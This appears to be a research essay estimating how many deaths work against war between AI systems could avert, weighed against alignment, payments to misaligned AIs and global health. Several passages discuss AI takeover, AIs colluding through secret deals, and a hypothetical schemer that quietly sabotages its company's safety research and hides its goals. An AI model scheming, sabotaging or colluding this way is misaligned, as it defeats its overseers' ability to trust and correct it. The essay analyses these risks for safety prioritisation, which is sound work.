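The United States has so far shown more interest in staying ahead in AI than in slowing down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Donald Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in other countries.

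Export controls are the measure in this section that governments are most clearly using already. They put China further behind the United States in AI. If the gap became large enough, Chinese AIs couldn't hope to win a war, and American AIs would have less need to strike early. But until then, the controls may convince China that its position is getting worse and that it should act soon.

### Talks between the United States and China

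In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments included AI in their regular trade talks for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments said the next round would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and other reports.

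According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

The channel could be useful after an accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and shuts down power stations in China. Chinese leaders might think the United States had attacked them and order their own AIs to respond. An early warning could prevent this. Smaller incidents have already crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives the example of an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal.

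But a government can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. The other side would also have to believe the warning, and a country that had attacked deliberately might claim the attack was an accident.

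The channel does nothing about the commitment problem, because China could know exactly how strong American AI was and still attack if it expected to be too weak the next year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. On the same trip they joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "must never be fought," as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. If both sides kept to the understanding about AI, people would have time to stop two military AIs that had misread each other.

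The understanding is weak, however. VOA notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. A side that secretly removed its human decision-makers could act faster. Even if neither side cheats, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns. A promise between governments also restrains only AIs that obey governments, so it offers little protection from misaligned AIs fighting for themselves.

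### Would honest advisers keep the peace?

Some people think that formal agreements matter less than whether leaders get good advice. Andrew Critch argued in an essay that competition among many AI systems and companies could cause human extinction, even if no single AI took over. A commenter replied that this would be hard to bring about without a severe alignment failure.

The commenter argues that power is concentrated in a few governments, especially those of the United States and China. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries over dangers much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest AIs would tell them that a war or an uncontrolled race would probably kill everyone, including the leaders and their families. A bargain would be feasible because it would involve so few governments, and they could develop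 AI more carefully while staying ahead of everyone else. Honest AIs would also help each government stop a company or its products from overthrowing it.

In the bargaining example, honest advice could change B's decision by correcting its estimate of how much it would lose in a war. B attacked because war was worth 30 to it and waiting at most 20. If its adviser told it that its losses would be 45 instead of 10, B would value attacking at −5 and do better to wait. But this works only if B can survive under a stronger A. If B expected A to destroy it later, an honest adviser might have to tell it to attack.

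If the argument is right, alignment would prevent most of these wars, and there would be much less reason to work on conflict separately. The commenter was skeptical of technical research on cooperation between AIs, since aligned AIs could do it themselves once they were smart enough. Critch was less confident, and put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI.

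Another participant described how a war could start even with honest AI advisers. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs that are excellent at many things but poor at making these decisions. The AIs commit to retaliating automatically and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. The first commenter found it implausible that leaders would give irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI that powerful to be reasonably good at predicting a disaster.

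That seems right for an AI with plenty of relevant experience, but nobody has experience of a war between AIs. Leaders may assume that an AI that beats their experts at everything else is also better at this. Competition may push them to use it before they have tested it properly. Even if they can take back control once fighting begins, they may not want to, because the enemy's AI would react within seconds, faster than their own generals could. Tests of how AIs behave in such conflicts could show leaders when an honest adviser is wrong.

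The commenter admitted that the two governments might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought this unlikely. The commenter also admitted that the situation could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers.

The argument fails if the advisers are misaligned. Better communication between the governments might expose one AI's lies, but it would help less if the AIs on both sides were lying, as they are in *AI 2027*.

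## How many expected deaths the work could avert

We can estimate how many deaths conflict-specific work would avert by multiplying four numbers:

deaths averted = N × q × d × r

- N is the number of people alive.
- q is the chance of a destructive war between AIs.
- d is the extra share of humanity that dies if there is a war, compared with what would happen without one.
- r is the share of q that the work removes.

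| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | UN projection |
| q | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 5% is McCluskey's ceiling on something broader; the others are illustrative |
| d | 10% | 30% | 50% | illustrative |
| r | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | illustrative |
| Expected deaths averted | 830 | 249,000 | 2.1 million | |

In the middle case, the work has a 1 in 10,000 chance (1% × 1%) of preventing a war that would kill about 2.5 billion people who would otherwise live. The work would almost certainly avert no deaths, but the expected number averted is 249,000.

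Only N, the world population, is well established. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN projection for July 2026 as 8.30 billion, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. The UN expects more than 9 billion people by 2037, so a later war would threaten somewhat more people, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the other inputs.

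Risk analysts often multiply guesses like this. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down the expected harm from terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the attacks are. But they decline to do the same for loss of control over AI because they think it would give "false precision." The same objection could apply to the table above, which is mainly useful for finding out which inputs matter and how large a side effect would cancel the benefit.

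### The chance of a war

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of q. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that advanced AI could easily lead to conflict but doesn't say how likely this is.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a website that divides existential risk into branches and lets users enter their own probabilities. One branch covers danger from several AIs. A companion post, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, explains that this branch includes both AIs that fight each other and AIs that conspire against humanity, so even a carefully chosen probability for it wouldn't be an estimate of q.

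The 5% in the high case is McCluskey's upper limit for the chance that a leading AI will want to attempt world conquest. A war would also require the AI to make the attempt and its rivals to be strong enough to fight back. If a third of such AIs attacked and half of the attacks led to a destructive war, q would be 5% × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.8%. On his view, the high case therefore overstates the chance of a war of conquest.

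Paul Christiano's guesses imply a higher number. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and another 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons around the time people build powerful AI, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. If conflict between AIs accounts for at least a quarter of the takeover risk, as his ranking of the causes suggests, q is at least about 3%. If it accounts for all of both risks, q is 20%.

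The 20% is certainly too high, since the second group includes terrorism and wars that humans fight. Even the 3% may be too high, because AIs can compete destructively without going to war. Christiano also says that his numbers change from day to day, and advises readers not to defer to them. Still, not everyone would accept McCluskey's 5% as an upper limit. It also covers only the period up to 2035, while Christiano's guesses have no fixed date.

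A 2020 survey suggests an estimate nearer the middle case. In it, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. The median estimate for a war between humans, made worse by AI, was between 10% and 12.5%. If AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of one caused by such a war is about 1%. But the survey had no separate option for a war that AIs fight for themselves, and it left out wars that kill billions of people without ending humanity's prospects.

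Forecasts of how many AIs will hold power don't help much. The forecasting site Metaculus asks in *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) whether advanced AI will lead to a singleton, meaning a world with a single dominant power. The forecast was 50% in October 2024, with a range from 17% to 74%, and had fallen to 33% by November 2025, with only 59 forecasters taking part. The other 67% is not the chance of a dangerous rivalry, because a singleton might be the winner of a war, and several powers might share the world peacefully.

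Disagreement this large is normal in forecasts about AI. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that one expert may say 15% where another says 80%, while two meteorologists forecasting rain rarely differ that much.

### Why only the extra deaths count

The value of d should include only people who would die in the war but would survive if the AIs made peace. It may be lower than the war's death toll, because two misaligned AIs that make peace may still take over together and kill many people.

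Suppose that a war kills a share w of humanity, and the winner then takes over and kills a share t of the survivors. Without the war, the AIs take over together and kill a share t of everyone. The difference is

d = w + (1 − w) × t − t = w × (1 − t)

If the war kills 25% of people, and a takeover kills half of those alive at the time, d is 12.5%. If a takeover instead kills 89% of them, as Levin's numbers suggest, d is less than 3%.

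The same war can therefore have very different values of d, depending on what would have happened without it. In each of these illustrative cases, the war itself kills 25% of people.

| Situation | Share who die with a war | Share who die without it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AIs fight for rival states, and peace would be safe | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs fight, and the winner takes over | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
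| Misaligned AIs fight, and humans regain control | 25% | 50% | −25% |

In the last case, the AIs damage each other so badly, or alarm people so much, that neither can take over. Preventing that war would lead to more deaths than allowing it. Nobody should want to rely on a war that kills 2 billion people to prevent a takeover, but the possibility that a war would do so lowers the average value of d.

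We can't get d from published death tolls either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) assumes that 25% to 35% of humanity, or 2 to 2.8 billion people, would die if an AI secretly prepared an attack and released a lethal virus. This is the total for an attack on humans, not the difference that a war between AIs would make. The playbook also describes a scenario in which an AI misreads Chinese maneuvers and both sides mobilize AI-directed forces, but it estimates only the economic cost of disrupted trade, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

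If the AIs are misaligned and a takeover would kill half of humanity, d reaches the high case's 50% only if the war would kill everyone. The 50% is easier to reach in the case McCluskey has in mind, where the leading AI is mostly aligned and peace would probably be safe for humans. In that case, a war that killed everyone would have a d close to 100%, roughly doubling the high estimate.

### The share of wars that the work could prevent

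There is no published estimate of r, and there is less to base one on. McCluskey's training measures could prevent a war only if the leading developer adopted them, their effect survived later training, and the AI's decision was close enough for a slight push toward negotiation to change it. If the chances of these three conditions are 20%, 25% and 20%, r is 1%. If two rival developers both have to adopt the measures, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, r falls to 0.2%.

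Later training may be the most likely reason the work would fail. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the later examples undid most of what a model had learned from its training documents.

The work also averts no deaths from wars that AIs would have avoided anyway. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI could help to resolve conflicts by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. But it warns that AIs that solve human cooperation problems may create harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

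The wars the work can prevent may also be atypical. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a war between misaligned AIs, with a d of 10%, and a 0.5% chance of a war started by a mostly aligned AI, with a d of 50%. The averages match the middle case. Preventing 2% of the second kind and none of the first would avert 415,000 expected deaths, while the reverse would avert only 83,000. McCluskey's measures probably do better than the averages imply, since they are most likely to influence a mostly aligned AI.

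### How much extra takeover risk would cancel the benefit

Training AIs to cooperate with each other might also make it easier for them to act together against humans. If it raises the chance of a takeover by x, and a takeover kills a share t of humanity, the extra expected deaths are N × t × x. The work breaks even when these equal the deaths it averts:

x = q × d × r / t

World population cancels out. With Greenblatt's estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that half of humanity would die in expectation, the results are:

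| Case | Rise in the chance of takeover that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.00002 percentage points |
| Middle | 0.006 percentage points |
| High | 0.05 percentage points |

In the middle case, increasing the chance of a takeover by about 1 in 17,000 would cancel the benefit. Nobody could measure so small a change, and Christiano's guesses vary by far more from day to day.

The thresholds are so low because takeover is the larger danger on these numbers. If the chance of a takeover is 22%, as Christiano guessed, and a takeover kills half of humanity, the expected deaths are 11% of humanity. For war in the middle case, they are 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. Takeover therefore accounts for about 37 times as many expected deaths, so training that cuts the risk of war by 1% does net harm if it raises the risk of takeover by more than about 0.027%. If the chance of a takeover is only 5%, the ratio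 falls to about 8.

More effective training doesn't necessarily help, because if training twice as hard for cooperation prevents twice as many wars and causes twice as many takeovers, any net harm also doubles. Whether the work raises or lowers the risk of takeover therefore matters more than how much it reduces the risk of war. Even the low case becomes a small gain if the work leaves the risk of takeover unchanged, and the middle estimate doubles if the work lowers that risk by 0.006 percentage points.

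This favors measures that don't help AIs conspire, such as a channel for governments to warn each other about AI accidents, and measures that might prevent some takeovers, such as training an AI to report every deal it is offered.

Greenblatt thinks that whether people expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90% probably shouldn't change what they do. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prevent takeovers, which are terrible either way. The difference matters more here, because if takeovers are deadlier, any takeover risk the work adds causes more expected deaths, and preventing a war saves fewer people. For example, a war between misaligned AIs might kill 60% of the people who would otherwise survive a takeover, with q and r as in the middle case. If a takeover would kill 25% of humanity, d is 45%, and the work can raise the risk of takeover by up to 0.018 percentage points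 before it causes more expected deaths than it averts. If a takeover would kill 90%, d is 6% and the limit is about 0.0007 points, 27 times lower than in the first case.

Counting only deaths also makes the test too lenient. Greenblatt points out that people who survived a takeover would still lose their power over the future, and that the future would probably turn out much worse. Anyone who cares about this should accept even less extra takeover risk in exchange for preventing a war, unless the war would itself have ended in a takeover.

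### What evidence would help most

The formula is a product, so doubling any input doubles the answer, and the input we know least about matters most. That input is r, even though q varies the most across the three cases, by a factor of 50, compared with 10 for r and 5 for d. The narrower range for r doesn't come from better evidence. McCluskey's and Christiano's guesses at least give us some idea of how large q could be, whereas r could easily be zero.

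Developers could learn something about both r and the sign by comparing how often copies of a leading model with and without McCluskey's training attack a rival, and how often they accept a secret deal.

Suppose the training cuts attacks by 30%. If takeover is 37 times as important as war, the training does more harm than good once it raises the risk of takeover by more than 30% / 37, or about 0.8% of its current level. If one takeover in ten depends on AIs making secret deals, and the risk of those takeovers rises in proportion to how often AIs accept such deals, the training would reach that limit by raising the acceptance rate by about 8%, for example from 5% to 5.4%. Researchers would need roughly 50,000 trials of each copy to have a good chance of detecting a rise that small, which is feasible for short scenarios that a computer can score, but not for long, realistic ones. They could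 detect a large rise in a few hundred trials, and it would be a good reason to drop the training.

Better estimates of q would also help, and they would take little effort to get. Forecasting sites could ask for the chance that AI systems will kill at least a tenth of humanity while fighting one another, with separate questions for AIs that obey governments and AIs that don't. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the relevant risk.

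## How the work compares with other priorities

Money and researchers that go to preventing war between AIs can't also go to alignment research, paying misaligned AIs for their cooperation, keeping the peace between great powers, or global health. Which of these looks best depends on whether we measure deaths, effects on the long-term future, or suffering.

### The size of each danger

In the middle case of the estimate of expected deaths, war between AIs has a 1% chance of happening and would kill an extra 30% of humanity. The table compares this with two other dangers. All the chances are illustrative. The 50% for takeover is Greenblatt's estimate.

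| Danger | Chance | Extra share of humanity that dies | Expected share | Cut in this danger that averts as many deaths as a 1% cut in war between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between AIs | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI takeover | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.06% |
| Nuclear war between great powers | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Takeover accounts for about 17 times as many expected deaths as war between AIs, so removing 1% of the risk of takeover averts about as many deaths as removing 17% of the risk of war. If $10 million of alignment research removed 0.1% of the risk of takeover, the same amount spent on preventing war would have to remove about 1.7% of the risk of war to be as cost-effective.

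Alignment research also prevents wars between misaligned AIs, whereas work specifically on AI conflict could either raise or lower the risk of takeover. In *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?*, McCluskey himself considers a gradual loss of power to AIs a bigger risk than war.

War between great powers at least has a historical record, with two world wars in the first half of the twentieth century and none since. The 5% and 10% in the table are still guesses. If a nuclear war killed 25% of humanity, the expected share of humanity killed would be 1.25%.

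Preventing great-power war overlaps with preventing war between AIs. If the AIs of the United States and China fought on their owners' orders, that would be a great-power war, and diplomats who settled a crisis over Taiwan would prevent it whatever weapons the two sides had. Their work is useful even if the middle period never arrives. But diplomacy can't stop misaligned AIs from fighting for themselves, and governments already employ many people to do it, so an extra $10 million would probably change little unless it went to work that governments neglect.

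### Paying misaligned AIs to cooperate

Another way to prevent takeover is to offer a misaligned AI a better deal than rebellion. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how this might work with schemers, which are AIs that hide their real goals and act strategically to advance them. In its hypothetical 2028 example, an AI called CoCo-Q quietly sabotages its company's safety research. It would like to take over the world but knows it is too weak, so it never tries, and nobody finds out that it is misaligned. The company then deploys a stronger successor, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to a takeover.

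A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. It would go roughly as follows:

1. The company offers to donate money to a foundation that looks after the AI's interests.
2. In return, the AI stops its sabotage, demonstrates how it can deceive people, and reveals security flaws and any signals that AIs use to collude.
3. The company trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that it keeps to the deal in other conversations.
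4. The AI can spend part of the money on anything harmless once people have checked part of its work. The rest stays invested until humans have better tools for judging whether it kept its word.

The AI might accept because it has no good alternative. It has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and its company will soon replace it. A successor's victory would help it only if the successor shared its goals or chose to reward it. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers failed to align it with their goals even without that constraint.

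Suppose CoCo-Q thinks that its successor has a 20% chance of taking over and, if it does, a 5% chance of rewarding CoCo-Q with a tenth of the universe. Staying loyal to the successor is then worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 10% = 0.1% of the universe. If humans offer 1%, have an 80% chance of staying in control and seem 50% likely to keep their promise, their offer is worth 0.4%. Humans can also discuss terms with CoCo-Q now, whereas the successor doesn't exist yet.

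The main obstacle is a commitment problem, much like the one that can cause war between AIs. The company could take the AI's confession and never pay. The AI normally forgets a negotiation when it ends, while the company keeps the transcript. AIs also can't enforce a contract in court, so Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees the AI can trust more than it trusts the company. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that humans control so much about an AI's situation that it can hardly tell whether a promise is genuine.

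Others are more hopeful. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the problem is easier than most people expect, and favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill argue that promises of small payments are credible, because they cost us little and developers can build a long record of paying. Small payments also do little to help an AI take over. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that AIs' inner experiences don't matter for making deals as long as the AIs respond to incentives.

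Given the numbers in the table, a payment program would need to remove only 0.06% of takeover risk to match conflict-specific work that removes 1% of war risk. It would remove that much if companies had a 10% chance of making a serious offer, the AI had a 10% chance of accepting and giving useful help, and this help had a 6% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. These chances are also guesses, and they are no easier to check than those for McCluskey's measures.

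But payments make conspiracies harder when they lead an AI to reveal collusion signals, whereas training AIs to compromise with each other may make conspiracies easier. Payments might also help prevent war, since an AI with money in a foundation would lose it if a war destroyed the world's economy.

Offering payment could also lead an AI that isn't scheming to claim that it is, so Redwood Research would pay only AIs that really were scheming and could help. A powerful AI that always wants more resources may ignore any affordable offer and try to take over. Payments are therefore most useful early, before any AI has a good chance of succeeding. McCluskey's measures are meant for the middle period, so a developer could reasonably want both.

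### A speculative price and a measured one

If a $10 million conflict-specific program were as effective as assumed in the estimate of expected deaths, it would cost about $40 per expected death averted in the middle case, $12,000 in the low case and $5 in the high case.

In *Our Top Charities*, the charity evaluator GiveWell lists four health programs it considers among the best places to donate. The costs listed are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024.

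| Program | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|
| Conflict-specific work, high case | $5 |
| Conflict-specific work, middle case | $40 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 |
| Conflict-specific work, low case | $12,000 |

The next health grant may achieve a little less per dollar than these averages. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has relaxed its standard and now accepts health grants that save a year of healthy life for $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). For a child who would live another 60 healthy years, that is $6,000 per death averted.

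On paper, the middle case is about 100 times more cost-effective than malaria medicine, but its $40 figure is a very different kind of number from the $4,000 figure for malaria medicine.

The $4,000 estimate rests partly on studies of children who received the medicine. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* estimates that the medicine cuts malaria deaths by 79%, with a plausible range of 67% to 85%. Across that range, the program's estimated value varies only from 15 to 19 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is the good the same money would do as cash for very poor people. The death rate among children who don't get the medicine is less certain, and varying it changes the estimated value from 8 to 25 times the benchmark.

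The estimated cost-effectiveness of conflict-specific work varies by a factor of 2,500 between the high and low cases, and that range leaves out the possibility that the work does nothing or does harm. GiveWell calls its own cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. The estimate here deserves much less trust than GiveWell's because no trials support it.

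Donors can find out more easily whether malaria medicine works than whether the conflict program does. Spending $10 million on malaria medicine would save about 2,500 lives, and if the medicine stopped working, the charity could notice and change course. The conflict program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving about 2.5 billion people. If no war happened, nobody would know whether the program had prevented one, so its staff could repeat the same mistake for years.

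A donor who chooses the speculative project with the lowest estimated cost per death averted, out of many, will often choose one whose estimate is far too low. Suppose that of every 100 projects estimated to avert a death for $40, one does so and the other 99 achieve nothing. The average cost is then $4,000 per death averted, the same as for malaria medicine. Conflict-specific work can therefore match malaria medicine even if it is only a hundredth as effective as the middle case assumes.

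That standard is easy to meet if the failures are harmless. But unlike malaria medicine, a failed project could raise the chance of an AI takeover. If a takeover would kill half of humanity and each of the 99 failures raised its chance by one in a million, each failure would cause about 4,150 expected deaths. The total would be about 411,000, more than the 249,000 deaths that the successful project averts.

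### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

McCluskey argues that even a tiny reduction in the chance of 8 billion deaths is worth a lot, but its value depends on how tiny it is. A reduction of one in a million averts 8,000 expected deaths, which would cost about $32 million to avert with malaria medicine. A reduction of one in a billion averts 8, which would cost about $32,000. So the argument supports spending a lot on the first and very little on the second, and nobody can tell which of them a given project would achieve.

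The argument supports work against engineered pandemics or takeovers equally well, so it shows that preventing war between AIs has value, but not that it should come first. To set priorities, we need to know which of these dangers a given sum of money would reduce most.

Some people distrust this style of reasoning. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough that its expected value exceeds the money in your wallet. Most people think you should keep the wallet, and some conclude that we should ignore extremely small probabilities.

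The low probability of success is a weaker objection to conflict-specific work than the lack of evidence for that probability. The program has an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a war in the middle case and a 1 in a million chance in the low case. People sensibly wear seat belts on trips where a serious crash is no more likely than that. But accident records show roughly how often seat belts save lives, while the 1 in 10,000 comes from multiplying guesses, one of which could easily be zero.

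The argument is more persuasive for cheap measures. Suppose an AI company spends $100,000 adding documents about cooperative AIs to its training data. This would be as cost-effective as malaria medicine if it averted 25 deaths in expectation. If a war would kill an extra 30% of humanity, the documents would only need to reduce its probability by about 1 in 100 million. The company could also do this without taking anyone off alignment research, though it would have to make sure that the documents don't help AIs conspire.

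### If the long-term future matters most

People who care mainly about the long-term future put less weight on the number of deaths. Christiano wrote in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover's chance of killing billions is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that the exact figure isn't a big factor in how much he cares about AI risk. He also cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilization. Greenblatt takes a similar view because he thinks a takeover would be very bad whether or not it killed billions.

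Soares said he had not studied the question in depth because he was mostly thinking about the future of the whole universe. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares doubted they would still feel this way after reflection.

Conflict-specific work looks worse compared with alignment research when the focus is on the long-term future. If any takeover ruins that future, a 10% chance of takeover is a 10% chance of losing it. A war between AIs ruins it only if the war leads to extinction or permanent misrule that peace would have avoided. If one war in five does so, a 1% chance of war is a 0.2% chance of losing the long-term future. Takeover is then 50 times as important as war, instead of 17 times.

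On this view, a war hardly matters if people rebuild and stay in control afterward, even if it kills 2 billion. A war between two misaligned AIs doesn't matter if one of them was going to win anyway. Most of the value of preventing war comes from cases like McCluskey's, in which a mostly aligned AI might lose a war it didn't need to fight. Malaria medicine looks like an even lower priority, unless saving lives now also improves the distant future.

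*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, argues, however, that even work that doesn't prevent an eventual takeover could prevent some of the deaths from earlier failed attempts. Better defenses against pandemics might do this, and so might peace between the AIs.

If the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, lowering the share of people who would die in one from 50% to 49% would avert about 8 million expected deaths. Someone who cares about people alive today should find that valuable even if the AIs still end up in charge, but someone who cares only about the long-term future would see little benefit. This is therefore one of the few cases where the death toll affects what to do.

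### Outcomes worse than extinction

The case for prioritizing conflict prevention is strongest for people who worry most about suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the group mainly researches how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation between powerful AIs, in order to reduce s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering).

War and s-risk are connected through threats. Suppose one AI cares about the welfare of people or other conscious beings and its rival doesn't. The rival can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless the first AI surrenders. If the first AI refuses, the rival may carry out the threat so that others will believe its future threats, even though it gains nothing from the suffering itself. The result could be much worse than everyone dying. Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might deliberately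 harm people, and expects that they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

Alignment doesn't remove the danger of destructive wars between AI systems and could add to it, because enemies can blackmail an AI that shares human values by threatening to make people suffer. The same threat wouldn't work on an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

An invented example shows how this can change the ranking. If losing the long-term future counts as a loss of 1, a 10% chance of takeover is an expected loss of 0.1. If there is a 1% chance of war between AIs, and one such war in 100 leads to an outcome 1,000 times as bad, the expected loss from those outcomes is also 0.1 (1% × 1% × 1,000). War is then as important as takeover, and since far fewer people work on it, the next dollar might well be better spent there. If the outcome is only 10 times as bad, the expected loss is 0.001, a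 hundredth of that from takeover.

People disagree about how bad suffering on a vast scale would be compared with extinction, which is partly a moral question. There is also no evidence for estimating the chance that a war between AI systems would lead to it. The case based on suffering risks (s-risks) therefore has the same weakness as other arguments from small probabilities of huge losses.

It also changes which trade-offs are acceptable. In the example with an outcome 1,000 times as bad, work that removed 1% of the risk of war would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of takeover by nearly 0.1 percentage points. When the comparison counted deaths, the limit was 0.006 points. Someone focused on s-risk might therefore accept training that made AIs more likely to conspire against humans if it also made them less likely to threaten each other. Most people would presumably object to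 that trade-off.

A person with this view would also choose different projects. They would prioritize surrogate goals, which give a blackmailer something harmless to threaten, and keeping spite out of training. Encouraging AIs to negotiate in general would matter less, and might make them easier to blackmail if it taught them to give in.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences. It devotes part of its research to finding out whether its own work, including its work on safe Pareto improvements, would reduce s-risks or could make them worse.

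### Who does this work, and with how much money

Very few organizations work mainly on conflict between AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk is probably the closest to the subject, and it is small. At the end of 2025 it hoped to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three researchers to run experiments on the characters of AI models, one researcher for more conceptual work and a community coordinator. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists a $200,000 grant in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Center also pays for other people's research, and its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists grantmaking among its charitable purposes.

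The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation involving AI more broadly. It gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to help establish a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on the foundations of cooperative AI. A more typical grant may be the $150,974 it gave Eugene Vinitsky for research on AI that adapts quickly and safely to new teams. Research like this could help AIs avoid conflict, but it isn't specifically about wars for control of the world.

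It is hard to tell yet what this money has achieved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) explains that the foundation's projects typically take years to have a measurable effect, and that many are still under way.

Global health receives far more money. Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which is 2,500 times what the Center was trying to raise, though Coefficient Giving calls this a one-off surge. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programs in the year to January 2026 and expects them to save about 86,000 lives.

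A small budget makes it more likely that an extra dollar would achieve a lot, though it doesn't prove that the field is underfunded. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a problem removes the same share of the danger. An extra dollar then does less the more money a problem already receives. Because takeover causes 17 times as many expected deaths in the middle case, an extra dollar would avert more deaths in conflict-specific work than in alignment only if alignment already received more than 17 times as much money. For example, if conflict-specific work received $5 million a year, alignment would have to receive more than about $85 million.

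Alignment may well receive that much, since leading AI companies employ staff to work on it. But this calculation assumes that doubling the money would reduce the risk of war as much as the risk of takeover, which is doubtful. Alignment researchers can test many of their ideas on today's models, and companies have commercial reasons to adopt the ones that work. Nobody can test what an AI would do with a real chance to conquer the world, and measures against war may need the agreement of competing companies.

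Conflict-specific work may also have attracted little money because there are few good projects to fund, or because most people in AI safety expect capable AIs to avoid war by themselves. A shortage of good projects would limit how quickly the field could grow. A $10 million program would be 25 times the sum the Center hoped to raise, and much of the money would probably go at first to finding and training people to do the work.
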